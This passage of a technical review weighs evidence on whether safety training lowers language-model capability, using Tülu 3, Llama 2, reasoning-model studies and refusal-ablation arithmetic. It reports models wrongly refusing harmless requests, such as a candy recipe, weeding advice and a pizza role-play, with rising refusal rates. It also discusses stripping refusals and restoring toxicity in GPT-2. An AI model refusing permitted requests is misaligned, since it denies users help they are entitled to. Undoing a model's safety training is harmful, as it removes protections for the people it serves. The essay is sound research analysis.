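| PopQA (facts about obscure subjects) | 29.3 | 29.5 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| BBH | 67.9 | 68.3 | +0.4 | +1.0 |
| DROP | 61.3 | 59.4 | −1.9 | −0.4 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 76.9 | +0.7 | −12.1 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 31.5 | 32.6 | +1.1 | −8.0 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 | 84.5 | −1.7 | −0.2 |
| HumanEval+ (stricter marking) | 81.4 | 79.6 | −1.8 | −0.9 |
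| IFEval | 72.8 | 71.0 | −1.8 | −2.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (wins against GPT-4 Turbo) | 12.4 | 12.4 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Average of these 11 tests | 57.1 | 56.5 | −0.6 | −2.1 |
| Safety (average of six tests) | 93.1 | 74.7 | −18.4 | +0.4 |

For this stage of training, the alignment tax on the capability average is

T = 56.5 − 57.1 = −0.6

which is nominally a small bonus. The model without safety data scored lower on six of the 11 tests, higher on four and the same on one. Its largest gains were in mathematics, but 0.7 points on GSM8K and 1.1 on MATH are within sampling error. Lambert and colleagues describe safety performance as "generally orthogonal" to general performance.

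The model in the last column, trained without the mathematics data, scored 12.1 points lower on GSM8K and 8.0 lower on MATH. It also scored 2.2 points lower on IFEval, although mathematics problems should teach a model little about following formatting instructions. Changes of about two points on a single test seem to be common when any large dataset is missing, so the lower programming scores are weak evidence that safety data help with programming.

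When Lambert and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model with five random seeds, its average over all 12 tests ranged from 59.8 to 60.1, so a full-point drop from safety training would probably have been noticeable. They kept the best of the five runs, which scored about 0.2 points above the mean, so the 0.6-point gain may partly reflect this selection. At 70 billion parameters, three seeds gave averages of 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. A drop of two or three points could easily have gone unnoticed in a single pair of runs at that size.

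Lambert and colleagues had chosen their data mixture partly by its scores on these tests, which could favor the full version, so they also used tests they had not looked at during development. On those, the model averaged 29.9 with safety data and 29.7 without it. The two versions scored the same on GPQA and on a new set of formatting instructions. The largest difference was 0.7 points in programming, or one of 148 tasks.

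The version without safety data also had 12% fewer training examples, and Lambert and colleagues found that average scores rose with the amount of instruction data. If the smaller dataset lowered that version's average score by half a point, it would have hidden a half-point loss caused by safety data in the other version.

### The later stages of Tülu 3

Lambert and colleagues report no matching test for preference training. Of the 425,145 prompts they selected for that stage, 63,695 (15%) came from the safety datasets. One experimental mixture added preference data based on CoCoNot prompts, and the resulting model averaged 61.17. The comparison included no mixture that differed only in lacking the CoCoNot data, so this score can't show the effect of adding it. The final reinforcement learning stage had no safety data to leave out, since its 29,946 prompts covered only mathematics and precise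 instructions.

The effect of the safety data in preference training is hard to guess from the earlier result. The model's safety score fell from 93.1 to 87.2 during preference training, even though the prompts included safety examples. GPT-4o rated the candidate answers for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, but not harmlessness, which may explain the fall.

The stages also affect one another. Ettinger and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved Olmo 3 Think more after preference training than directly after instruction tuning. So a change that makes no difference after instruction tuning could still matter by the end of training, and only a leave-out experiment covering the whole recipe would show that.

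### Llama 2 with increasing amounts of safety data

In *Llama 2*, Meta trained six versions of one model on the same helpfulness data, about 900,000 examples, plus 0, 1, 10, 25, 50 or 100% of roughly 100,000 safety examples. Meta then scored the versions for safety and helpfulness using two of its reward models, which predict how highly human raters would judge an answer.

As safety data increased, the safety score rose sharply and the average helpfulness score stayed level. Meta suggested that the model already had enough helpfulness data to keep the added safety data from making it less helpful. A recipe with fewer helpfulness examples might give a different result.

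A steady helpfulness score is only indirect evidence about capability. A reward model estimates which answers people would like, and it may give a high score to a proof with a wrong step or a program with a bug. Meta also used these reward models to train its chat models, so both could have the same weaknesses.

Refusals of harmless requests did increase. Meta wrote 210 borderline prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, such as one asking for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a type of candy. The share that the model wrongly refused rose from 15% to 27% as Meta added safety data. On the ordinary helpfulness prompts, wrong refusals rose from one to eight, only 0.05% of those prompts.

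The average helpfulness score could not have registered those eight refusals. In one of them, the user asks the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza, who considers pineapple on pizza "an abomination", and then invites her out for a slice. With half of the safety data, the model accepted enthusiastically and received a helpfulness score of 0.81. With all of it, the model objected to the word "abomination" and scored 0.04. If all eight refusals lost about 0.8 in this way, the average over roughly 16,000 prompts would fall by

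8 × 0.8 / 16,000 = 0.0004

The user with the pizza question gets a much worse answer, but the average hardly changes. To find such losses, a developer has to test the borderline requests separately.

Meta also compared two intermediate versions of its chat model, one trained with adversarial prompts during reinforcement learning and one without. Helpfulness scores showed no general decline. This comparison covers reinforcement learning, a stage the Tülu 3 experiment didn't test. However, the two versions may differ in more than their safety prompts, and the scores again came from Meta's reward models.

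*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the next generation, found that 8-billion-parameter models needed a larger proportion of safety data than 70-billion-parameter ones to become comparably safe. It was also harder to reduce harmful answers in the smaller models without increasing wrongful refusals. If small models need more safety data, they are also the most likely to lose capability from safety training. The small effect in the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 is therefore somewhat more reassuring about larger models, although those would still need to be tested.

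### A few hundred safety examples

Both Meta and Ai2 used about 100,000 safety examples. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, tested whether far fewer would be enough. They added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The safety examples were based on questions people had written to provoke harmful answers. Each was paired with a safe response from gpt-3.5-turbo, usually a refusal.

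They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on each mixture. The table's AlpacaEval column gives the percentage of each model's answers that ChatGPT preferred to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Safety examples added | BoolQ | OpenBookQA | PIQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.16 | 34.8 | 79.65 | 30.17 |
| 100 | 76.88 | 34.2 | 79.65 | 31.17 |
| 300 | 77.22 | 34.6 | 79.71 | 31.83 |
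| 500 | 77.13 | 34.8 | 79.54 | 34.17 |
| 1,000 | 77.16 | 35.2 | 79.33 | 30.83 |
| 1,500 | 77.25 | 34.6 | 79.76 | 33.50 |
| 2,000 | 77.09 | 34.6 | 79.33 | 33.00 |

The scores show no trend. On the three multiple-choice tests, the version with 2,000 examples is within 0.4 points of the version with none. AlpacaEval scores vary more, but the differences are within noise because Bianchi and colleagues used only 300 of its prompts. They obtained similar results with a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA and with Falcon 7B, a model from another developer.

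Between 500 and 1,000 safety examples were enough to make the model's answers substantially less harmful. With 2,000 examples, about 9% of the data, the model responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as how to kill weeds. The multiple-choice scores could not reflect this because a model can't refuse to answer those tests.

None of the four tests covers mathematics or programming, where a loss of reasoning ability would be easiest to see. Bianchi and colleagues also stopped at 2,000 safety examples, and they expect that too much safety training would damage a model. Their results are good evidence that a modest amount of safety data doesn't have to reduce general knowledge or common sense, but they don't show where the damage would begin.

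### Refusals that came with the other data

Tülu 3 still learned to refuse when trained without the safety datasets. In Lambert and colleagues' evaluation, this version scored 74.7 on six safety tests, about the same as Meta's finished chat model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which scored 75.2.

A model can earn part of that score without refusing anything. In XSTest, one of the six tests, 250 of the 450 prompts are harmless, so a model that answered everything would get more than half of them right. But it would do badly on the other tests, where most of the prompts are harmful. RLHFlow SFT V2, another fine-tune of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, scored only 43.5 on the same safety average.

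The other instruction data are a likely source of the remaining refusals, because many of the answers came from OpenAI models that had already had safety training. Lambert and colleagues generally kept existing answers by people or leading models, and used GPT-4o to write new ones when a prompt had no answer or had one from a weaker model. They removed answers that mentioned a model or its developer, which would catch a refusal that mentions OpenAI but not one that only apologizes and declines. Bianchi and colleagues had noted a year earlier that Vicuna and other early chat models learned ChatGPT's refusals in the same way.

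The 100,000 real GPT-4 conversations that Tülu 3 took from WildChat seem the obvious source of its 74.7 safety score without safety data. It isn't clear how much they contributed, because Lambert and colleagues did not train a version without both WildChat and the safety data. When they removed only WildChat, the safety score rose from 93.1 to 95.2, possibly because GPT-4 had answered many requests that the safety tests expect a model to refuse. Some of the 74.7 may also come from Llama 3.1's pretraining, if the text included conversations with chatbots.

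These inherited refusals limit what the experiment can measure. Suppose learning to refuse at all lowers a model's capability by three points, and learning to refuse more thoroughly doesn't lower it further. Both versions of Tülu 3 would have lost the three points, so the comparison would show no difference in capability. Strictly, the result applies only to the additional safety training that raised the score from 74.7 to 93.1.

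Bianchi and colleagues had a cleaner baseline. Alpaca's answers also came from an OpenAI model, but LLaMA trained on them without added safety data gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions, so it had evidently inherited few refusals. Its benchmark scores barely changed when safety data was added, which is better evidence about the effect of learning to refuse in the first place, although the tests were narrower than Ai2's. With a large modern dataset, a researcher could try to delete every refusal from the general data as well, but would risk the problem Hartford had with WizardLM, where a filter for refusals also deleted useful answers.

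### When safety examples replace other examples

In all three experiments, the amount of other data stayed the same. A developer with a fixed training budget may have to drop some ordinary examples to make room for safety data, which can lower capability even if the refusals themselves do no harm.

*Safety Mid-Training* (2026) varied the mixture in this way during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and instruction tuning. It kept the total amount of data fixed and raised the share of unsafe prompts from 0 to 100% in steps of 25 points. Only the 25% mixture kept successful attacks below 9%, wrongful refusals below 10% and the average general usefulness score above 81%.

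When the total number of training examples is fixed, any loss of usefulness at higher shares of safety data could come from the added safety examples or from the ordinary ones they displaced. A third version that removed the ordinary examples without replacing them would help to separate the two. The developer loses any benefit from the displaced examples either way, but that loss is not part of the tax as defined here, which keeps everything except the safety training the same.

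The content of the safety data also had a large effect on usefulness. The examples in *Safety Mid-Training* include reasoning about a request's intent, the knowledge relevant to it and its likely consequences. Compared with training on the full examples, leaving out the knowledge lowered a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average usefulness score by 11.7 points, and leaving out the consequences lowered it by 16.4. All versions still scored above the starting model on both safety and usefulness. Safety data can evidently teach a model something useful, so the alignment tax depends on how developers write the data as well as on how much they use.

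### Open recipes in 2025 and 2026

Newer open models allow more comparisons, but most of them change several things at once. Latif and colleagues found that Olmo 3, like Tülu 3, became less safe during preference training, but they caution that comparing the released versions can't isolate a cause because their training data and objectives differ. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares a model with a different architecture to Olmo 3 on knowledge and reasoning, and leaves the effect on safety to future work.

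*MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report* (2025) describes a leave-one-out experiment on a small Meta model. The developers left out each of seven instruction datasets in turn and found that performance fell most without Tülu 3 or a science dataset. But they removed all of Tülu 3, including its mathematics and programming data, so the result doesn't show what effect its safety examples had. In a final stage, they trained the model on safety and on identifying itself correctly, and write that they "trade-off benchmark performance" to do so. This is direct testimony that such a stage can lower benchmark performance, at least in a small model, but the safety examples may not be responsible for all of the loss.

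Yoon and colleagues' experiment on Qwen3 8B is closer to a true leave-out test, but it measured excessive caution more than math or programming ability.

In the fully open Apertus models, most of the refusals appeared after instruction tuning. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports refusal rates on a difficult set of mostly harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The 8-billion-parameter model refused 3.6% of them after instruction tuning and 81.5% after the alignment stages that followed. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 2.9% to 67.6%. Most of the increase came from preference training. Some of the requests are reasonable to refuse, so the final rates overstate the problem, but the increase is still very large. An experiment that left safety data out of only the instruction tuning stage, as Ai2's did, would be a poor measure of the cost of alignment in a recipe like this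 one.

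## Safety training added to reasoning models

Leaving the safety data out of Tülu 3 made no clear difference to its capability. But Tülu 3 is a chat model, and safety training may reduce the capability of reasoning models more, because they depend on working through a problem in writing before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave a finished reasoning model ten minutes of safety training on eight processors, and its average score on three hard benchmarks fell by almost half.

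### One model before and after safety training

The experiment follows a two-stage pipeline in which a chat model first learns to reason at length and then learns to refuse harmful requests. For the first stage, Huang and colleagues downloaded s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had made from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model. They then fine-tuned all of its weights on 1,000 safety examples, going through the set five times.

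Huang and colleagues did the safety training separately with two datasets. In DirectRefusal, which they assembled themselves, the reasoning for every harmful request is the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In the examples from SafeChain, the model considers the request for several paragraphs before it declines. To measure safety, they asked each version of the model 1,000 new harmful questions and had another model judge the answers.

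| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen chat model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model with lower scores on all three benchmarks than the Qwen chat model it came from. These losses are far too large to be sampling error. The SafeChain losses are less certain. The ten-point loss on AIME is only three problems, and the GPQA loss of 14 questions out of 198 barely exceeds the rule-of-thumb threshold for paired scores, though the 4.2-point loss on MATH-500 is clearer.

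Huang and colleagues repeated the GPQA test on two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model, one from DeepSeek and one called LIMO. DirectRefusal lowered both scores by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's score by 1.0 point and LIMO's by 8.1. SafeChain did not make LIMO safer, since its share of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%, so LIMO's lower score is hard to regard as a tradeoff for safety.

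### Why short refusals may cost more

Every DirectRefusal example trains the model to stop reasoning after one sentence. All of the prompts are harmful, so the data has no examples of long reasoning on harmless tasks such as mathematics problems. The model may learn to reason briefly about everything.

Suppose a model solves 92% of MATH-500 when it reasons and 40% when it doesn't. If it skips its reasoning on 83% of the problems, its score is

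0.17 × 92 + 0.83 × 40 = 48.8

which is what s1.1-32B scored after DirectRefusal. The model would still be as good as before whenever it reasoned. Counting how often it skipped its reasoning would show whether this explanation is right.

Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether training on short reasoning does as much damage as training on none. They fine-tuned four reasoning models on 1,000 safe answers to harmful prompts, plus DeepSeek-R1's answers to 100 harmless prompts, which included its usual reasoning. In one version of the data, the safe answers contained short reasoning written for each prompt. In another, the space for reasoning was empty and a stock refusal followed. The table gives averages over MATH-500, AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench. The "distilled" models are smaller ones that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning.

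| Model | Before | Short reasoning | No reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1 7B | 58.4 | 59.7 | 58.4 |
| Distilled R1 8B | 47.2 | 42.8 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80.0 | 77.0 | 66.8 |
| Distilled R1 32B | 73.5 | 75.3 | 54.4 |

In the two larger models, empty reasoning lowered scores by 13 and 19 points, while short reasoning lowered one model's score by 3 points and left the other's unchanged. Short reasoning is therefore not the main problem at that size. The two smaller models don't show this pattern.

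Each model's losses were also concentrated in one subject. After training on safety data without reasoning, Qwen3 14B lost 38 points in programming and almost nothing in mathematics, while the 32B model lost 40 points on MATH-500 and gained slightly in programming. A general decline in reasoning should have lowered both scores, so it seems more likely that each model stopped reasoning on one kind of prompt.

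### The tax as a before-and-after difference

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, turned this kind of comparison into a formal definition. If J is a model's average score on reasoning problems, then

tax = max( 0, J(before safety training) − J(after safety training) )

For s1.1-32B the tax is 63.4 − 32.5, or 30.9 points, with DirectRefusal, and 7.1 points with SafeChain.

If safety training is a separate last stage, the same subtraction applies: T = C(counterfactual model) − C(official model). The counterfactual model is the model from before that stage, so researchers can observe it directly. They don't have to remove refusals or allow for damage from editing the model.

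Unlike T, this tax can't be negative, so a gain in score counts as zero, which makes averages misleading. If safety training has no real effect on two models, and noise raises one score by two points and lowers the other by two, the average change is zero but the average tax is one point.

The model from before the safety stage has also had some safety training. The Qwen chat model behind s1.1-32B gave harmful answers to only 16.7% of the questions, and reasoning training then undid much of this caution. If learning to refuse had already made the Qwen model less capable, both s1.1-32B and its safety-trained versions may have inherited the loss. As with Tülu 3, the experiment therefore measures only the capability lost to further safety training, not any lost when the model first learned to refuse.

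### Safety data in the model's own style

*SafeChain* (2025) had reported that training on its dataset, also called SafeChain, preserved performance in mathematics and programming. Training on another safety dataset, WJ-40K, lowered a distilled R1 7B model's score on LiveCodeBench from 39.3% to 14.5%. *SafeChain*'s finding is compatible with Huang and colleagues' results, although they present the two as contradictory. A DeepSeek model wrote the reasoning in the SafeChain dataset, and the paper tested the dataset on DeepSeek models. The DeepSeek model in Huang and colleagues' experiment answered only two fewer GPQA questions correctly after safety training. They conjectured that safety data do less damage when they resemble what the model would have written itself.

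Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this conjecture in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* by having each model restate the safety examples in its own words before training on them. They used DirectRefusal and two datasets with written reasoning, R1-ACT and STAR-1. The scores below are averages over four reasoning and knowledge benchmarks.

| Model and dataset | Before | Original examples | Restated examples |
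|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, DirectRefusal | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 |
| s1.1-7B, R1-ACT | 57.8 | 21.1 | 42.3 |
| s1.1-7B, STAR-1 | 57.8 | 40.7 | 44.1 |
| s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal | 68.4 | 47.0 | 60.1 |

Restating the examples reduced the capability loss every time, and the models stayed nearly as safe. With DirectRefusal, the 7B model gave safe answers 96.3% of the time after training on restated examples and 99.5% after training on the originals. The R1-ACT result also shows that including written reasoning in the examples is not enough to prevent this loss. R1-ACT's examples assess each request in a fixed series of steps, yet training on them reduced capability almost as much as training on DirectRefusal's single sentence.

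It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from matching the model's style. Restating DirectRefusal also replaces one fixed sentence with a thousand different passages, which could help by keeping the model from memorizing the sentence. Xie and colleagues found that models trained on the original examples kept repeating such stock phrases, and they use this to explain why the models' answers to MATH-500 problems shared so little wording with their earlier answers. If a model answers a math problem with a stock refusal, part of its lost accuracy is a loss of willingness rather than ability.

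The scores may also depend on a 5,000-token limit on reasoning and answer combined. Before any safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, half what an ordinary Qwen chat model of the same size scored (57.4%). The limit probably cut off many of its answers. If so, safety training that changed the length of its reasoning could raise or lower its score without changing how well it reasons.

Models needed very few examples to start refusing again. Training the 7B s1.1 model on ten DirectRefusal examples raised its share of safe answers from 38.3% to 89.3%, which suggests that it had kept most of its Qwen predecessor's ability to refuse. Training on ten examples also made it refuse about half of a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

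Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, used no outside data. They told each model that a prompt was harmful and that it should refuse, and kept its reasoning and answer if a safety classifier approved them. They then trained the model on these responses, with that instruction removed, and on its own answers to harmless prompts. Qwen3 4B's average on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 74.5 to 77.2, while its share of harmful answers on one test fell from 38.2% to 9.6%. Across seven models, the average rose for four and fell by no more than a point for the other three.

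Two variations support the explanations above. When Lee and colleagues deleted the reasoning from the refusals, a distilled R1 8B scored 64.1 instead of 67.6. When they trained Qwen3 1.7B on safety data written by a distilled R1 of similar size, its average fell 22.6 points.

### Smaller changes to the weights

The method of training matters as well as the data. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained three distilled R1 models on DirectRefusal but restricted how far the weights could move. Their method, LoRA, leaves each weight matrix W as it is and learns a small addition to it:

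W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

Here α is a fixed scaling factor, and B and A are narrow matrices whose shared dimension, r, is called the rank. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 25 million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 1 adjusts 10,000.

A rank-1 update made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, and their scores in mathematics, science and programming stayed close to the original, with slight drops in a few cases. Xue and Mirzasoleiman reason that refusing requires a change in only one or a few directions, as Arditi and colleagues' experiment on 13 chat models would suggest. They think full fine-tuning also changes many other directions that the model needs for reasoning. Because the examples were the same, the refusals in them can't by themselves explain a loss of 30 points.

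Lee and colleagues also used LoRA, and with it DirectRefusal lowered the average score of their seven models by only 1.5 points. But it sometimes improved safety only slightly. Qwen3 4B lost 0.2 points, and its harmful answers on the test mentioned above fell only from 38.2% to 33.1%. A small loss in capability means more when the model has become as safe as one that lost more.

### Safety training with rewards

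Huang and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, and they caution that reinforcement learning might give different results. *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that how much supervised safety training harmed reasoning depended on the dataset, and it recommended reinforcement learning as more robust. SAVeR² is a detailed attempt at safety training with reinforcement learning.

Sun and colleagues first fine-tune a model on 100 safety examples, then train it further by rewarding answers it generates itself. For harmful prompts, GPT-4o grades whether the reasoning identifies the danger, whether anything in the response is harmful, whether the reasoning and answer agree, and whether the refusal includes something useful. Sun and colleagues call these rewards "verifiable", though a grade from another model is less certain than a check of a mathematical result. During this stage, the model also trains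 on mathematics, programming and other problems.

Each training step combines a change to the weights that improves safety, s, with one that improves reasoning, r. When the two conflict, meaning that s · r is negative, Sun and colleagues remove the conflicting part of s:

s′ = s − ( s · r / |r|² ) r

If s = (−3, 4) and r = (1, 0), then s · r = −3 and s′ = (0, 4). The adjusted step s′ still improves safety but no longer has a component that opposes reasoning. Erasing a refusal direction uses the same arithmetic, which here is applied to changes in the weights during training. The adjustment removes the conflict only approximately, because the effect of a step is not exactly proportional to its size.

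The table shows results for three distilled R1 models. The capability score averages five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge.

| Model | Capability before | Capability after | Safety before | Safety after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.9 | 47.4 | 31.0 | 82.7 |
| 7B | 65.5 | 64.8 | 44.0 | 92.8 |
| 14B | 73.4 | 73.8 | 65.8 | 94.3 |

The tax, as Sun and colleagues define it, is 0.7 points for the 7B model and zero for the other two. A single AIME problem is worth 0.7 points in these averages, so none of the three shows a clear loss. The full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86.6% to 85.3% on MMLU, which is a small loss but larger than sampling error if the test included all of the roughly 14,000 questions.

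The practice problems could have raised the scores and hidden a loss from safety training. Suppose they alone would have taken the 14B model from 73.4 to 76. Safety training would then have lowered its score by about two points, even though the score rose overall. Sun and colleagues compare each combined step with a step for reasoning alone when deriving their method, but their benchmark tables compare the finished model with the one they started from.

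Another of their tests suggests that practice on reasoning problems did hide some loss of capability. When they left those problems out of the 7B model's training, it scored 30.1% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 39.8% before any safety training. That loss of 16 problems out of 166 is larger than noise would explain under the rule of thumb for paired scores. With the full method, the model scored 33.7%, recovering only part of the loss.

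### Separate and mixed safety training

Developers seldom train the way Huang and colleagues did in *Safety Tax*. The paper notes that DeepSeek's last stage of reinforcement learning for R1 trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together. Ai2 mixed Tülu 3's safety examples with its other data. Microsoft did the same when it retrained R1, and did not report a loss in general knowledge or mathematics. In such a mixture, the model keeps practicing problem-solving while it learns to refuse. The 1,000 examples in *Safety Tax* included no such practice, and no later training restored the lost capability.

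The 31-point loss is therefore a poor estimate of how much capability an official reasoning model loses to safety training. It is still good evidence that safety training can cause a large loss, which the experiments on Tülu 3 and Llama 2 had not shown, and that a developer who adds refusals at the last minute should test the model's reasoning again.

### Whether safety is the cause

Any narrow fine-tuning at the end of training might have done the same damage. To find out, a researcher could fine-tune a control model in the same way on examples that have nothing to do with safety, and split the loss in two:

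J(before) − J(after) = [ J(before) − J(control) ] + [ J(control) − J(after) ]

Late fine-tuning in general accounts for the capability lost between the original model and the control, and the safety content accounts for the loss between the control and the safety-trained model. Huang and colleagues did not train such a control, but experiments on other subjects approximate one.

Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, fine-tuned four reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions. The training answers included explanations but not the separate reasoning these models write before answering. The models quickly stopped producing that reasoning, even though the training used LoRA and contained no refusals. In several cases they remained accurate on the problems where they still reasoned, so they had lost the habit of reasoning more than the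 ability. Not rewarding the models for omitting the reasoning largely prevented the collapse. This supports the explanation that DirectRefusal reduces capability because of what its examples teach models about reasoning.

Training on examples with full reasoning can also weaken a model. *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a distilled R1 8B on medical reasoning made it worse at mathematics and less likely to correct itself. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) measured what two Qwen2.5 chat models forgot after training on new mathematics problems. Answers without reasoning caused the largest losses on older mathematics tests, reasoning written by GPT-4o caused smaller ones, and reasoning in the model's own style caused almost none. Xie and colleagues found the same advantage when safety data used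 the model's own wording.

Much of the loss in *Safety Tax* therefore probably comes from the form of the examples and the training method. It still counts towards the tax for that recipe, because skipping the safety stage would have avoided it. But the results with LoRA and self-written data show that developers can also avoid most of the loss while keeping the refusals.

None of these experiments trained the same model on safety data and ordinary data under the same conditions, so they don't show how much the safety content itself reduced capability. A direct test would replace DirectRefusal's prompts with 1,000 harmless questions, each followed by one fixed sentence of reasoning and a short, correct answer. If s1.1-32B also lost 30 points after this training, that would suggest the refusals added nothing to the loss.

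## Why a stripped model is not the model without safety training

Researchers who add safety training to a finished reasoning model can still test the version from before that training. People who compare an official model with a stripped one usually have no such version. They have two scores, and at least four effects contribute to the difference D between them:

D = R − E + G + A

D is the stripped model's score minus the official model's. R is the part of the alignment tax that the model recovers when it loses its refusals, and E is the damage done by the edit. G is the gain from any new training. It is zero for a weight edit and negative if the new data make the model worse. A covers measurement artifacts, such as a faulty server or a benchmark that marks refusals as wrong answers.

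The tax, T, doesn't appear in the equation because the part that the stripped model doesn't recover, T − R, lowers both scores equally and cancels out.

### What D can and can't establish

Suppose safety training lowered a model's score by 1 point, and removing its refusals recovers half a point. The table shows what two people might find if one edits the weights clumsily and the other fine-tunes the model on good new data. It also includes two weight edits of models whose scores safety training lowered by quite different amounts.

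| Case | True tax T | R | E | G | A | Observed D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy weight edit | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Fine-tuning on good new data | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | +3.5 |
| Weight edit, no tax | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Weight edit, large tax | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Safety training seems to have raised the score by a point if the comparison is with the clumsily edited model, and to have lowered it by 3.5 points, more than three times the true loss, if the comparison is with the fine-tuned model. A result of −1 fits a true loss of 0, 1 or 10 points equally well.

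A weight edit can still set a lower limit on the tax. With no new training and careful testing, G and A are close to zero, so D = R − E. Edit damage can't raise a score, and an edit can't recover more capability than safety training removed, so T must be at least as large as D. If a refusal-ablated model reliably scored four points above the official one, safety training would have lowered the score by at least four points. Even this estimate could be too high if the edit also removed unhelpful caution that came from the rest of post-training. A tie or a lower score sets no upper limit on the tax. Since refusal-ablated models have shown almost no clear gains, the lower limit they set is about zero.

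One also can't assume that E is small. It varied widely between edited copies of the same model in Young's 2025 comparison, and Young's later study showed that a low first-token KL divergence doesn't guarantee a small E. For an uncensored fine-tune, D doesn't even give a minimum, because new data can add or subtract several points, as happened with Zephyr and Hermes.

### What removing refusals leaves behind

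R can be small even when the tax is large, and the arithmetic of refusal ablation shows one reason. Let W₀ be a weight matrix as it would have been without safety training, and let Δ be the change that safety training made to it. The official model then has W₀ + Δ. Ablation deletes whatever the matrix writes along the refusal direction. If P picks out that part, then

W(stripped) = (W₀ + Δ) − P(W₀ + Δ)

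and the stripped model differs from the counterfactual model by

W(stripped) − W₀ = (Δ − PΔ) − PW₀

The part in brackets is everything that safety training changed outside the refusal direction. It stays in the stripped model, along with any loss of capability it caused. PW₀ is what the counterfactual model, which had no safety training, would have written along the refusal direction. The edit also deletes PW₀, which can cause edit damage.

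Stripping can leave some of safety training's changes in place and can remove things that safety training didn't add. The stripped model has the same weights as the model without safety training only if these two parts cancel, which in practice means both must be close to zero, and neither seems to be. Nakamura found that the largest shift between base and chat models was only weakly aligned with the refusal direction, though some of that shift comes from instruction tuning. Arditi and colleagues found that base models already use the direction to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

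An edit can't restore lost training time either. If a developer dropped some mathematics problems to make room for safety examples, removing the refusals doesn't teach the model what it would have learned from those problems. This loss falls outside T, however.

Safety training can also change how a model answers requests that it doesn't refuse. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes early models that recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Anthropic's researchers thought they had overtrained these models on harmlessness and undertrained them on helpfulness, and they partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts. Suggesting therapy isn't a refusal, so an edit aimed at refusals might not remove the habit. Similarly, if the reasoning model that lost 31 points after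 DirectRefusal had learned to stop reasoning after one sentence, it might answer every request after an edit and still cut its reasoning short on mathematics problems.

### An experiment with all three models

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) offer a rare chance to compare a model before alignment, after alignment and after the alignment was undone. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, they used preference training to make GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, write less toxic text, and then looked for what had changed inside it.

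Each layer of GPT-2 medium has 4,096 components, and each component has a trigger k and an output v. When an activation x reaches the layer, each component adds

σ(x · k) v

where σ turns negative values into something close to zero. A component therefore contributes little unless x points roughly the same way as its trigger. Lee and colleagues found components whose outputs make insults and obscenities more likely.

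Preference training hardly changed these components, or any other weights, but many tiny changes across the layers together shifted x away from the toxic components' triggers. Lee and colleagues conclude that the training bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text without removing it.

They then made seven of the toxic components easier to trigger. The table shows the model's toxicity on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, along with two measures of its general performance. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A value of 21.7 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing at random among about 22 tokens. F1 measures how much the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlap with the real text, so higher is better.

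| GPT-2 medium | Toxicity | Perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 21.70 | 0.193 |
| After preference training | 0.208 | 23.34 | 0.195 |
| After the toxicity was restored | 0.458 | 23.30 | 0.195 |

Undoing the effect of preference training on toxicity restored all of the toxicity but almost none of the lost performance. Preference training had raised perplexity by 1.64, and undoing its effect on toxicity lowered perplexity by 0.04, about 2% of the increase. Someone who compared only the preference-trained model with the one whose toxicity had been restored would have found no sign that the training had reduced performance.

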